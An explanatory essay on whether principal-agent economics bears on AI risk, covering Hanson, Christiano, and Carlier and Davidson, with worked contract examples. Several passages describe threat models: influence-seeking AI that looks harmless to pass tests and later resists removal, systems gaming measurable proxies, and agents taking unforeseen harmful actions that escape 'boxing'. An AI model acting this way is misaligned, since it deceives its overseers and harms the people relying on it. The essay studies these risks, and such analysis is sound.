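# Why principal-agent models rarely have an agent smarter than the principal, and what that means for AI accident risk

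## Principal-agent models and the dispute over what they say about AI

A principal-agent model is an economic model of delegation. One party, the principal, hands over a task and bears its results. The other, the agent, carries it out and may have interests of its own. A landlord who lets a field to a sharecropper is a principal, and so is an insurer whose customer may or may not drive carefully. Economists use these models to work out what terms the principal should offer, and how much she loses by delegating even under the best possible terms.

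AI developers also delegate, and some worry that their systems will pursue something other than what the developers wanted, which makes principal-agent models a natural comparison. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2019) used this comparison to challenge one account of AI catastrophe, arguing that the large body of research on agency problems contains nothing of that size. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson (2020) replied in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* that this research almost never has an agent more intelligent than its principal, and that the few models in which somebody has overlooked a possible action teach little about AI accidents. Both sides rely on a small piece of theory, most of which can be shown in one numerical example.

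### A task, an agent and a contract

In *The Theory of Incentives I*, Laffont and Martimort (2001) treat delegation as a problem when the principal and the agent want different things and the agent knows something the principal does not. If the principal knew everything the agent knew, she could write terms that made it do exactly what she would have done herself. The agent's private knowledge may concern a fact, such as its own costs, or its own conduct. Economists call the second case hidden action, or moral hazard, because the principal sees the result but not what the agent did. A landlord, for example, sees the harvest but not the hours worked in the field.

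*Moral Hazard* (Acemoglu, 2011) defines a contract as a rule that sets the agent's pay according to things the parties can observe and write into an agreement. Pay can therefore depend on the harvest but not on the hours worked. Laffont and Martimort also assume that the principal makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer and that a court enforces the agreement. The agent accepts if the offer is at least as good as its best alternative, and anything it gains beyond that minimum is its agency rent.

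Suppose a task is worth 100 to the principal if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The agent can work or shirk. Working raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8, but it takes time and effort that the agent counts as a loss of 10. Both parties are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average payoffs, and the agent's alternative to this job is worth zero. Work is worthwhile because it adds 40 in expected value, more than the agent's loss of 10.

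If the principal could watch the agent, she would pay 10 for work and nothing for shirking. The agent would come out even and she would keep 80 − 10 = 70. But she cannot watch, so she has to attach pay to the result. Call the pay after success *w* and the pay after failure *f*. The agent works only if working leaves it at least as well off as shirking:

0.8*w* + 0.2*f* − 10 ≥ 0.4*w* + 0.6*f*

This simplifies to *w* − *f* ≥ 25, so the principal must pay at least 25 more for success than for failure. The agent must also be willing to take the job, which requires 0.8*w* + 0.2*f* − 10 ≥ 0.

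The result depends on whether the principal can fine the agent. Limited liability rules out fines by putting a floor on pay, which Acemoglu writes as the condition that pay can never be negative. The cheapest contract that gets the work done then pays 0 for failure and 25 for success. The agent expects to earn 0.8 × 25 = 20, and effort costs 10, which leaves a rent of 10. The principal keeps 60, which is less than the 70 she would have if she could watch the agent, but more than the 40 she would get by paying nothing and letting the agent shirk.

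Without the floor, she can pay 15 for success and charge 10 for failure. The gap is still 25, so the agent still works. Its expected pay is now 12 − 2 = 10, which just covers its effort, so the rent is zero.

| Terms | Pay after success | Pay after failure | Agent's gain, net of effort | Principal's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal sees the effort | 10 | 10 | 0 | 70 |
| Effort hidden, no fines | 25 | 0 | 10 | 60 |
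| Effort hidden, fines allowed | 15 | −10 | 0 | 70 |

### Where the rent comes from

In the comments under the 2020 post, the LessWrong contributor Wei Dai asked why imperfect monitoring should give an agent any rent, since agents competing for a job ought to underbid one another until none remains. Dai had also found a lecture with a model in which the agent earned no rent, despite diverging interests and imperfect monitoring, because the principal made a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Carlier and Davidson partly agreed, and changed their claim that agents will get some rents to say that they "could". They also answered that competition would have to be nearly perfect to remove rents entirely, which it rarely is in real markets.

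In the example, an agent that shirks under the no-fines contract still succeeds by luck four times in ten and is paid 25 each time, for an average of 10. The principal cannot tell a lucky shirker from a worker, so she has to make working at least as profitable as shirking. This gives the agent a rent of 10. Fines remove the rent because a shirker then gains 15 four times in ten and loses 10 six times in ten, for an average of zero.

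Competition does not change this in the way Dai expected. The principal in the example already has all the bargaining power but still leaves the agent 10. Suppose a rival offers to do the job for 20 on success. The rival would net 6 by working and 8 by shirking, so it would shirk, leaving the principal with 32 instead of 60. She should therefore reject the lower bid. Rivals could instead pay for the job in advance. A rival that pays 10 at the start and collects 25 on success ends up with 15 after a success and −10 after a failure. This is equivalent to the contract with fines, so limited liability rules it out too.

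So Dai was right that hidden action alone need not produce a rent; there must also be a limit on how much the agent can lose. The textbook chapter *Further Topics in Moral Hazard* covers a well-known related case, efficiency wages, in which the employer pays more than the minimum the worker would accept because she values the incentive more than the saving.

Competition can still shrink the rent by letting the principal pick a different agent. An agent whose effort costs only 5 needs a bonus of 12.5 and earns a rent of 5. Carlier and Davidson, who drew this point from an economics paper on the rise of agency rents, expected it to matter for AI because copying a system is much easier than training another person. They also expected an opposing effect, since more complex and opaque tasks are harder to monitor and so leave larger rents, but they did not claim to know which effect would be larger.

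### Christiano's two-part story

The argument began with a scenario in *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The scenario supposes that people have already put AI to work across much of society. Christiano wanted it to replace a picture of catastrophe that he thought was probably wrong, in which one powerful, malicious system surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else.

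Its first part concerns measurement. Machine learning can try a huge number of strategies and keep those that score well, so it is strongest where people can measure success quickly. It is much easier to find out by trial and error what will make Bob vote for Alice than to help Bob work out whether he should. Likewise, it is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and to increase wealth on paper than real control over resources. People will give AI systems measurable goals as stand-ins for the ones they care about, and with enough optimization, pursuing the measurable goals will stop serving the real ones. Automated law enforcement, for instance, ends up suppressing complaints and creating a false sense of security.

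For a while people notice such failures and patch them. Eventually the patching becomes too complicated for human reasoning and is also done by trial and error, aimed at another measurable goal. People get richer during this period, but they slowly lose the ability to steer society. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper".

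The second part concerns systems that seek influence for themselves. Training searches through many policies, or ways of choosing what to do, and keeps those that perform well. An influence-seeking policy would also perform well, because doing the job properly is a good way to gain influence. Christiano did not claim to know how often training would produce such policies. One reason to worry is that a wide range of goals leads to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrow target. However, training changes policies gradually, and it might settle on roughly the right behaviour before any policy is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score.

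Once influence-seeking systems are common, removing them requires people or programs that understand more than the systems do. Otherwise, a system can pass the test by looking harmless. The danger is greatest during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when some automated systems fail, their failures cause others, and influence-seeking systems have more to gain from the aftermath than from continuing to behave well. This is the "bang", as opposed to the earlier "whimper", and Christiano thought that people would probably be unable to get rid of the systems afterwards.

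Christiano himself remarked that the early stages would look much like corporate lobbying, or like principal-agent problems in human institutions.

### Hanson's objection

Years earlier, Hanson had argued with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, about whether a single AI system could improve itself so fast that it took over the world within days. Hanson had cited the economic record against that idea, since most innovation arrives in small steps spread over many places. He now cited the research on agency problems against Christiano.

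He distinguished two costs of delegation. Agency rent is what the agent gains. Agency failure is what the principal misses out on because the relation is difficult, and it can occur even when there is no rent. Suppose the shirking agent in the example succeeds with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4. Work still adds 20 in expected value at a cost of 10, but inducing it now takes a bonus of 50, which would leave the principal with only 40. She accepts the shirking and pays nothing, because that leaves her with 60. The agent earns no rent, and the net gain of 10 from working is lost.

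Hanson thought it plausible that losses from agency problems and the rents agents earn both grow roughly in proportion to what people get out of their agents. As Hanson read him, Christiano had to believe the far stronger claim that as AI systems become more capable, rents and failures outgrow the benefits until people are worse off than before on an apocalyptic scale.

In the model, the scaling claim holds exactly if the value of success and the cost of effort grow by the same proportion. Doubling both doubles the rent to 20 and the principal's gain to 120. The claim does not hold in general, because doubling only the value of success leaves the rent at 10. The rent can also rise with nothing more at stake, reaching about 17 if a shirking agent succeeds half the time. The model therefore supports proportional growth only as a reasonable default, which is how Hanson offered it. Whether AI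 would fit that default depends on how more capable systems affect monitoring.

Hanson also argued that researchers have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. They have found many other things that make agency harder, including hidden information and hidden actions, noisy results, impatience, risk aversion, and agents who are hard to replace or can coordinate with each other. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, which Hanson equates with "infinitely smart" ones, yet the resulting rents and failures are typically modest. He also drew an analogy with a child monarch choosing advisers, and concluded that the burden of argument lies with anyone who says AI is radically different from the cases in a literature of some 234,000 papers. Even if AI agency problems turned out to be unusually severe, he saw no case for trying to solve them long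 before anyone knew the details.

The example supports Hanson's point about the agent, which already makes its best choice between working and shirking and would do nothing different if it were cleverer. But the model also assumes a principal who reasons perfectly. She knows both probabilities, the cost of effort, and that working and shirking are the only options, and she finds the figure of 25 by solving the agent's problem for it. She can also decline to hire, so no contract she signs can leave her worse off on average than doing without the agent. These assumptions about the principal help keep the losses modest, so the result can't be attributed entirely to the harmlessness of smart agents.

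### What Christiano said he meant

Before publishing their post in February 2020, Carlier and Davidson put Hanson's reading to Christiano, who rejected it. He told them that his scenario does not need unusually high rents. Ordinary rents are enough to make AI systems collectively richer, and people then face a competitor after having been the only powerful group. He compared this to the rise of China, which in his view makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. Even without conflict, people would have lost something, because they care about their share of influence over the future as well as their wealth.

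If people delegate a million tasks on the no-fines terms, they gain 60 million between them and their agents accumulate 10 million. Each contract has done what its principal expected, but the model does not cover what the agents later do with their 10 million. Carlier and Davidson imagined an employee who spends her earnings on a gun and shoots her employer. This is a terrible outcome for the employer, but the harm is not part of the agency rent. The size of rents is therefore some indication of how quickly AI systems could grow rich, but little indication of how much people would lose if they did.

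In a later interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described the worry as humans delegating to something like 100 billion AI employees. Together, these employees are far more powerful than humans, who eventually find that they can no longer reverse the arrangement, even if no single employee overcharges.

Rents still matter because Hanson and Christiano agree that they are what would make AI systems rich. Hanson pointed out that without rents, the wealth AI creates could go to its owners, much as slave owners took most of what slaves earned above subsistence. Carlier and Davidson therefore thought it worth modelling how large AI rents might be, and in 2020 they knew of nobody doing so. They also saw that the idea needs care when applied to AI, because an AI system draws no wage, though computing power could play the same role, and a system that its operators switch off after each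 run would find it hard to save.

Christiano's answer fits the second part of his scenario better than the first. Automated law enforcement that hides the crimes it was meant to prevent fails at its assigned task, which is agency failure in Hanson's sense. Carlier and Davidson acknowledged that some of the original wording suggests things getting worse in absolute terms, and they called Hanson's interpretation reasonable. They also reported a doubt from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who noted that societies have used more proxies and optimized for them harder since the industrial revolution, while life has kept improving. Hanson's objection keeps some force against the slow first part of the scenario, at least as Christiano first wrote it.

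### Accident risk

The older picture of AI catastrophe, which Christiano set aside, raises the question differently. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) sorted the long-term risks from AI into instability, lock-in and accidents, and traced the case for worrying about catastrophic accidents mainly to Yudkowsky's essays and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In the standard story, one system jumps far ahead of every other system and every human. Researchers then give it a simple goal, which it pursues in a way they did not intend. In the usual example, a factory owner tells such a system to make as many paperclips as possible, and it takes over the world's resources to do so.

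Garfinkel had doubts about this story. It assumes that a single system's abilities will leap suddenly, which he saw little reason to expect. It also assumes that the system gets its goal after its abilities, whereas in machine learning developers usually supply the goal or the feedback first and the abilities develop through training. And systems already learn things that nobody can specify precisely, such as how to recognise a face, so he did not see why human preferences should be uniquely hard to learn.

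The comparison with economics depends less on a leap in AI capability than on whether the agent does something the principal did not foresee. Carlier and Davidson singled out three conditions: the agent thinks of a new action that furthers its goal, the action harms the principal, and the principal has not anticipated it. Accident risk, in this sense, is the risk that an AI system pursues its given goal through a harmful action its developers did not foresee. Policy writers often use "accident" more broadly. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), for example, is concerned with fragile systems that fail unpredictably in cars, hospitals or power plants. In the narrower sense, a system causes harm by doing what its goal calls for rather than by breaking down. Carlier and Davidson used an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which someone asks a machine to reverse the acidification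 of the oceans and it develops a catalyst that does so but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

Suppose that, in the example, the agent's action set (the list of things it can do) includes a third action that the principal has not thought of. This action costs the agent 2, always produces the result that counts as success, and does 10,000 of damage. The principal still offers 25 for success and expects to gain 60. The agent would gain 10 from working and 23 from the third action, so it takes the third action. The principal ends up with 100 − 25 − 10,000 = −9,925.

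Here the loss falls inside the delegated task, and the action that causes it is the one the principal's contract rewards most. In Christiano's scenario, as he explained it to Carlier and Davidson, every task a principal delegates could leave her better off, whereas in the accident scenario a single task can ruin her. The accident scenario therefore conflicts more directly with the modest losses reported in the literature, and Carlier and Davidson accepted that Hanson's critique could apply equally well to accidents. They described the loss as a very high agency rent, using "rent" to mean the principal's loss. On the usual definition, the agent's rent is only 23, and almost all of the loss is agency failure.

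Carlier and Davidson argued in their defence that nearly all principal-agent models give the principal perfect knowledge of what the agent can do. Such models cannot show that accidents are unlikely, because they exclude accidents by assumption. They also argued that modelling a principal who lacks this knowledge would teach us little.

### The general difficulties

The rest of the 2020 post lists five obstacles to applying the literature to AI of any kind, from most to least serious. The most serious is that few models have a principal who is less capable than the agent. The next is that results are brittle, meaning they depend heavily on the exact assumptions. In the example, allowing fines reduces the rent from 10 to zero. Carlier and Davidson inferred that nobody should expect one general answer to how large AI rents will be, and added that rents are too narrow a measure because people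 also care about other losses. The models also assume that somebody can enforce the contract, which may not be true with a very powerful system. Finally, they assume that agents work for pay, which Carlier and Davidson considered a minor problem because computing power could stand in for wages.

Hanson answered in the comments that the post had misdescribed him. He said his claim was about who bears the burden of argument, not that the literature was strong evidence against high rents. He also dismissed the criticism that the models are brittle and limited as a complaint that anyone can make about any theory. Carlier and Davidson replied that they did not think economic theory was useless, only that the existing models describe different situations.

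Hanson has a point about brittleness, since a critic who says only that the models are brittle has not said which assumption fails for AI or in which direction the result would move. The complaint that the models rarely include an agent more capable than its principal does identify an assumption. Hanson's own argument depends on that assumption, because most of the models in which he found "infinitely smart" agents causing little trouble have an equally smart principal.

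## What it means for an agent to be more intelligent than its principal

People often delegate because the agent is better at something. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, list the usual reasons: the agent may have greater capabilities or better knowledge, or its time may be worth less. In that loose sense, it is normal for an agent to be more capable than its principal, and economists have modelled this for decades. Carlier and Davidson's claim that such models are rare can therefore hold only for some kinds of advantage. An agent can have an advantage in skill, information, reasoning, computing power or awareness. Standard models routinely include the first two but leave out the other three.

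### Five kinds of advantage

An agent has more skill if it does the job at lower cost or with better results. A plumber, for example, fixes in twenty minutes a leak that would take the owner a day. Principal-agent models can represent this by changing the agent's costs or chances of success. In the earlier example, the task is worth 100, and working costs the agent 10 and raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8. If fines aren't allowed, the principal has to offer a bonus of 25 for success, which leaves her with 60 and gives the agent a rent of 10. A more skilled agent that succeeds with chance 0.9 when it works needs a bonus of only 20, because its effort makes a bigger difference to the result. The principal then keeps 72 and the rent falls to 8. If the same skill also raises the agent's chance of success when it shirks to 0.5, the bonus goes back to 25 and the rent rises to 12.5. The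 principal still keeps 67.5, so she gains from the agent's skill in both cases.

An agent has better information than its principal if it knows more about the state of the world, meaning the facts that determine which decision is best. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, gives the example of a child protection service in Pennsylvania that uses an algorithm to score reports of maltreatment. A social worker may know things about a family that the score leaves out. Such private information is one of the main reasons principal-agent theory exists, and researchers who apply the theory to AI still start from it. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026), for example, bases its case about systems built from language models on information asymmetry and misaligned goals, neither of which is a difference in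 reasoning or awareness.

Better reasoning means drawing better conclusions from the same information. Two chess players know the same rules and see the same board and every move, but one of them notices a forced win five moves deep that the other misses.

An agent with more computing power can do more calculation in the time available. Someone planning a delivery round through twelve towns can put them in about 479 million different orders. She may know that she could find the shortest route by measuring every one, but only a contractor with a computer can do it. She can still measure the route the contractor proposes, so an advantage in computing power does not always prevent the weaker party from checking the work.

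Finally, one party has greater awareness if it knows of possible actions that the other has never thought of. A landlord writing a lease twenty years ago might have banned pets and smoking but not letting the flat to tourists by the night. She would have left that out because it never occurred to her that a tenant could do it, not because she thought it unlikely.

### What "infinitely smart" assumes

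In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson described the agents in economic models as "infinitely smart" because they "reason exactly correctly in every possible situation". But the possible situations in a model are the ones the economist has written down. A perfectly rational agent makes the best choice from a list of options, however short that list is.

The principal in these models reasons as well as the agent, so the models leave out one source of harm, which a small change to the example shows.

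Suppose the principal knows all the facts but makes a mistake in using them. She works out that paying 12.5 for success gives a working agent 10 on average, which covers its effort. She overlooks that a shirking agent would also collect the money the four times in ten that it succeeds. If the agent overlooks this too, it works as she expects and she keeps 70. A more careful agent notices that shirking would bring it 5 on average, while working would leave it with nothing after the cost of effort, so it shirks. She then keeps 35, less than the 40 she would get by paying nothing.

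If the same two agents work for a principal who makes no mistakes and knows which agent she has hired, she offers the careless one 12.5 and keeps 70, or offers the careful one 25 and keeps 60. The agent's better reasoning costs her 10, compared with 35 for the principal who makes mistakes.

Models in which both parties reason perfectly cannot show what a difference in reasoning would do, so economists' failure to find a problem in them is weak evidence that none exists. Hanson's example of a child monarch does have a weaker principal, but he offered it as an intuition, not as a result derived from the models.

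The example also gives Hanson some support. The principal who makes mistakes ends up only 35 worse off than she would have been with an equally careless agent. The difference in reasoning has a modest effect here because she knows that the agent can only work or shirk, and neither option can do her much damage.

Korinek and Balwit describe a link between goals and actions that depends on the same assumptions. They write that fully specifying an agent's goals in a given environment also determines its actions, apart from ties, because one can work out which action serves the goals best. A developer who has chosen a system's goal can use this link to predict what the system will do only if she knows the environment, including every available action, and can reason about it as well as the system does. Korinek and Balwit treat a clear and perfectly known relation between goals and actions as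 an idealized benchmark, and they list the step from goals to actions as one of the places where alignment can fail.

### An agent that knows more

Economists have studied differences in information more thoroughly, and their results mostly favour Hanson. The standard model dates back to Bengt Holmström in 1977. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) sets out its simplest version, in which no money changes hands and the principal can only control the agent by choosing a set of permitted actions, called the delegation set.

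Suppose a head office has to decide how much stock a shop should order, on a scale from 0 to 1. Local demand is equally likely to be anywhere on that scale. Head office wants the order to match demand, and its loss is the square of the difference, so an order that misses by 0.2 means a loss of 0.04. The shop manager always wants to order slightly more than demand, by an amount *b*, called the bias.

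If head office decides alone, its best order is 0.5, the middle of the scale. Its average loss is then 1/12 (about 0.083), the variance of demand.

If it lets the manager decide, the result depends on how often he knows what demand is. Suppose he learns it with probability *q*. When he knows it, he orders demand plus *b*, and head office loses *b*². When he does not, he orders 0.5 plus *b*, and it loses 1/12 + *b*² on average. Putting the two cases together gives

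average loss from delegating = *b*² + (1 − *q*)/12

If the manager has a bias of 0.1 and never learns demand, head office's loss from delegating to him is 0.093, so it should decide for itself. Delegating becomes the better choice once he learns demand more than 12% of the time. The loss from delegating falls to 0.052 if he learns demand half the time and to 0.010 if he always does.

The formula also separates the loss due to the manager's ignorance from the loss due to his bias. With an unbiased manager who had the same information, head office would lose (1 − *q*)/12, so the conflict of interest adds *b*², or 0.01, however much the manager knows. In this model, a better-informed agent brings larger benefits without increasing agency failure, which is even more favourable than the proportional growth Hanson suggested. Ball and Gao reach a similar conclusion when the agent has to make an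 effort to learn the state. If learning takes less effort, the agent learns more often and the principal is better off.

Head office could instead ask the manager about demand and make the decision itself. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared these two arrangements and found that a principal does better by handing over the decision as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, explain that this is because a biased agent distorts its report much more than it would distort the decision.

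In the shop example, a manager with a bias of 0.1 would exaggerate any exact figure, so head office cannot take exact figures at face value. He can credibly report only whether demand is above or below 0.3. Head office then orders 0.15 after a low report and 0.65 after a high one. At a demand of exactly 0.3 he would like an order of 0.4, halfway between the two, so he has no reason to lie when demand is on either side of 0.3. Head office loses 0.031 on average, about three times what it loses by letting him decide.

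It can do slightly better by letting him choose any order up to a limit. For a manager who always knows demand, the best limit is 1 − *b*, which stops him from over-ordering when demand is very high. The table compares the four arrangements for such a manager.

| Arrangement | Average loss with bias 0.1 | Average loss with bias 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Head office decides alone | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Head office asks, then decides | 0.031 | 0.083 |
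| Manager decides freely | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Manager decides up to the cap | 0.009 | 0.054 |

With the larger bias, the manager can no longer tell head office anything credible, and giving him full freedom is worse than having head office guess. A cap at 0.7 makes delegation worthwhile again. Head office can choose that cap because it knows how biased he is and what every order on the scale would do.

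Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof tested a similar choice in a laboratory. A manager had three projects to choose from, and only the worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three of them both wanted the same project, while in the fourth the manager wanted project A and the worker wanted project C. A manager who forbade C earned 90 points fewer than one who allowed it when C would have suited both of them, and 70 more when their interests conflicted. Managers who delegated imposed tighter restrictions as conflict became more likely, although many managers kept the decision and relied on the worker's messages. The worker's only advantage was again information, since the manager knew all three projects and what each would pay in every situation.

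### When a better-informed agent makes things worse

The shop manager's knowledge helps head office partly because his bias stays the same as he learns more. When managers are left free to decide, head office's loss is 0.090 with one who always knows demand but has a bias of 0.3, and only 0.052 with one who knows demand half the time and has a bias of 0.1. Dessein's result also requires the principal to know the bias. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof point out that when the size or direction of the conflict depends on something only the agent knows, communication may become more informative, and either communication or full delegation can be better for the principal.

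A principal who delegates can do worse when the agent becomes better informed, even if the agent's bias is fixed and known. Xu found this for decisions with only two options. In Xu's model, the agent is a human and the algorithm belongs to the principal, but the mathematics would be the same if the roles were reversed.

Suppose the head of a child protection office counts a missed case as a loss of 7 and a needless investigation as a loss of 3, so she wants an investigation whenever the chance that a child is in danger exceeds 30%. The social worker finds investigations burdensome and opens one only when the chance exceeds 60%. In a particular case, the algorithm estimates the chance at 70%. A social worker who knows nothing beyond that estimate will investigate, and the head's average loss is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9.

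Suppose the social worker learns a little about the family, which moves the chance to 50% or 90%, equally often. At 90% he still investigates, and the average loss is 0.3. At 50% he closes the file, although she would have wanted an investigation, and the average loss is 3.5. The average over both cases is 1.9, more than double the loss when he knew nothing. The loss rises because a little knowledge gives him a reason to do what he already preferred. If he learned the truth for certain, the loss would fall to zero.

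Xu's principal knows the social worker's preferences and how good his information is, so she can avoid this loss by keeping the decision whenever his information would lead him to choose differently from her. She could not do that under a rule that always leaves the final decision to a human, and Xu found that such rules can lead to worse decisions than using no human at all.

Both models also assume that the principal knows every available action. Suppose the shop manager could discover a way to falsify the accounts that he prefers to any order and that loses head office 5. If a manager who always knows demand discovers it one time in a hundred, the average loss from delegating rises from 0.010 to about 0.060. Head office would then do better with the manager who knows demand only half the time, provided that manager never discovers how to falsify the accounts.

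A cap on orders does not prevent the agent from falsifying the accounts, because that is not an order. The theory rules out this problem by assuming that the agent can choose only from the delegation set. Carlier and Davidson compared this to "boxing" an AI system, or confining it so that it can take only approved actions. They noted that the theory assumes boxing works, so it cannot be used to judge whether boxing would work.

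### The advantage that accidents require

The accident scenario only requires the agent to be aware of one harmful action that the principal has not thought of, even if she knows more than the agent about everything else. Carlier and Davidson expected the danger to grow with intelligence, because a more intelligent system will think of more ways to achieve its goal.

The other advantages can contribute to this one. Better reasoning and more computing power help an agent find actions that nobody else has considered, information helps it recognise when they would work, and skill determines whether it can carry them out. Russell's ocean-cleaning machine would need all of these to invent and use its catalyst. But a simple program that tries thousands of actions at random and keeps whichever scores best can find something its developers never imagined, without understanding it. An agent can therefore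 surprise its principal while being less intelligent than she is in most respects.

Developers can also think of an action but fail to foresee that the system will take it. Carlier and Davidson mentioned two ways this might happen. A developer might wrongly believe that the system is incapable of the action, or might not realise that the action would satisfy the system's goal. An ordinary economic model can represent the first, a mistaken belief, as a probability that the principal has set too low. The second is a mistake in reasoning, like that of the principal who offered 12.5 without noticing that the agent would do better by shirking. Unawareness differs from both because the action does not appear in the principal's reasoning at all, so she has assigned it no probability or payoff.

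Carlier and Davidson did not separate these cases when they looked for models with a weaker principal. They described such a principal as one whose rationality is more limited than the agent's, and counted a model of unawareness as an example.

It is hard to distinguish unawareness from poor reasoning when an agent builds its actions out of simple parts. A developer who lets a system type commands into a computer knows its whole action set in one sense, since every action is a sequence of keystrokes. But she has thought about almost none of those sequences and could not work out what most of them would do, so knowing the whole set does not tell her which ones to forbid.

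## How rare models with a weaker principal are, and why

Carlier and Davidson searched extensively, including by asking several contract theorists, and found two papers in which the principal's rationality is more limited than the agent's. One, *Moral Hazard With Unawareness*, has a model in which either party's rationality can be limited.

### What the searches found

Carlier and Davidson did not say which databases they used, what terms they searched for or which neighbouring fields they covered. LessWrong recommended the post to readers but objected to this omission in its curation note. Without those details, nobody can repeat the search. However, the search would be badly wrong only if it had missed a great many papers. Even if it missed nine such papers for each one it found, the total would be about twenty, in a literature that Hanson put at some 234,000 papers.

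Hanson said in a LessWrong discussion that economists have some models of boundedly rational principals with perfectly rational agents, and that these models do not show huge added rents. He said that anyone who believes relative intelligence creates large agency problems should offer a concrete model in which it does. When a reader asked which existing models he meant, Hanson linked to a general search for the phrase "principal agent". The reader checked the five review papers cited in Hanson's original post, searched further, and found no such models. Hanson then sent a second search link and three papers, and the reader replied that all three papers limit the rationality of either the agent alone or both parties equally.

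One of the three, *Bounded Rationality in Principal-Agent Relationships*, supports the reader's claim. It reports a laboratory experiment on hidden action and explains the results with a model in which players make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would reduce their payoff more. The model predicted behaviour better than standard theory did, but could not explain the contracts offered. Nothing in its summary suggests an agent that reasons better than its principal, so Hanson's claim about such models has no example to support it.

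Carlier and Davidson also relied on *Behavioral Contract Theory* (Kőszegi 2014), a review of contract models that borrow from psychology. The people in these models may feel losses more keenly than gains, put too much weight on the present, dislike unequal outcomes or overrate their own abilities. Kőszegi found that in almost all of this work, the agent has the psychological trait while the principal is fully rational and usually just wants profit.

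This is good evidence about psychological biases, but weaker evidence about the models that matter most for AI. Kőszegi deliberately left out research in which people fall short of full rationality because thinking or gathering information takes resources, such as a 2009 paper by the economist Jean Tirole. The review would therefore exclude models in which the principal has less computing power than her agent.

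Auster and Pavoni (2024), in *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*, reported that most contracting models with unawareness have a fully aware principal and an agent who has overlooked something. They named one exception, Francetich and Schipper (2020), in which the principal has not thought of some of the costs an agent might have. She still knows every action the agent can take, so the model leaves out what an accident requires, which is an action the principal has not thought of. Auster and Pavoni's own model is another exception, because the agent can keep the principal unaware of some of the agent's options.

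The imbalance seems real, even if the figure of two was never a proper count and is now out of date. Auster and Pavoni described the same imbalance that Carlier and Davidson had found, and they were writing about procurement managers and financial experts, with no stake in the argument about AI. As economists presenting a new kind of model, though, they had some reason to stress how unusual it was.

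### Why economists usually limit the agent

Takuro Yamashita, a microeconomist whom Carlier and Davidson consulted, attributed the rarity of models with a weaker principal to the questions economists have asked. He thought economists could model a limited principal, but that most questions involving bounded rationality require a limited agent. A typical case is a company, the principal, selling to households, the agents. The company has lawyers, experience and data on thousands of customers, while each customer reads the terms once, without those resources.

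The theory of exploitative contracting covers this case, studying contracts designed to profit from the other side's mistakes. Kőszegi credits DellaVigna and Malmendier (2004) with first pointing out that a firm may design a contract to make its customers' mistakes worse. In Heidhues and Kőszegi's (2010) model, lenders offer credit that looks cheap if the borrower repays quickly and add a large penalty for falling behind. The borrower is the weaker party because she does not know how impatient she will be when the bill arrives.

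Suppose a lender offers a borrower 100 today. She can repay 100 after one month, or she can pay 40 after one month and 85 a month later, for a total of 125. When the first bill comes, she will treat a payment due a month later as if it were only 70% of its size. Paying in two parts will then feel like paying 40 + 0.70 × 85 = 99.5, slightly less than 100, so she will choose it. When she signs, however, she believes she will treat the later payment as 72% of its size. Paying in two parts would then feel like paying 40 + 0.72 × 85 = 101.2, so she expects to repay 100 after one month. She therefore expects the loan to be free, but she ends up paying 25 for it.

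She misjudges herself by only two percentage points. The lender chose the 85 to fall between what she will do and what she thinks she will do, and in Heidhues and Kőszegi's model it can do this however small the borrower's mistake. A borrower who knew her true figure would anticipate the extra 25.

Models with a weaker principal are rare partly because of how economists name the roles. In contract theory, the principal is the party that designs the terms, so a lender is the principal even though the borrower isn't doing a job for it in any ordinary sense. Designing terms that exploit someone takes sophistication. When one side of a market understands the contract better, that side usually drafts it, so the smarter party is usually the one called the principal.

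According to Schumacher and Thysen (2022), models of a boundedly rational agent usually give it biased beliefs about what its actions will achieve. The best contract for the principal may then leave the agent worse off than if it had refused the job. Schumacher and Thysen doubt that such exploitation can last once the agent gains experience. An AI developer can learn from an accident the way a borrower can learn from her first penalty, but only if the developer survives.

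Another reason is probably technical. A standard model contains one problem inside another. The agent picks its best response to the contract, and the principal, who can predict that response, picks the best contract. An economist who limits the agent changes only the inner problem. Kőszegi illustrates this with a worker who hates losses and may produce a low, medium or high output. Conventional theory predicts three different wages. When the model includes the worker's dislike of losses, the employer still solves his own problem perfectly, but the cheapest contract has only two wages, a low one for low output and a higher one for anything better.

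Limiting the principal changes the outer problem and makes "the best contract" ambiguous. It could mean the contract that looks best to her or the one that would actually serve her best. The economist also has to decide what kind of mistake the principal makes, and the result depends on that choice.

In the earlier example of the task worth 100, the right bonus is 25, which leaves the principal with 60. If she wrongly believes that a shirking agent succeeds 20% of the time instead of 40%, she offers about 17, the agent shirks, and she ends up with 33. If she believes the figure is 60%, she decides that effort is not worth paying for, offers nothing, and gets 40. The two errors are the same size but lead to different contracts and losses, and the theory gives an economist no basis for choosing which one to study.

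Unawareness makes this harder. Auster and Pavoni's principal knows her own payoffs only for the actions she has thought of, and she can permit only actions that she can name. To analyse her choices, Auster and Pavoni need a separate description of the game for each party's view of what can happen. By contrast, the simplest case, in which an overlooked action ruins the principal, needs almost no analysis. The microeconomist Daniel Garrett suggested to Carlier and Davidson that this may be why economists have rarely studied it.

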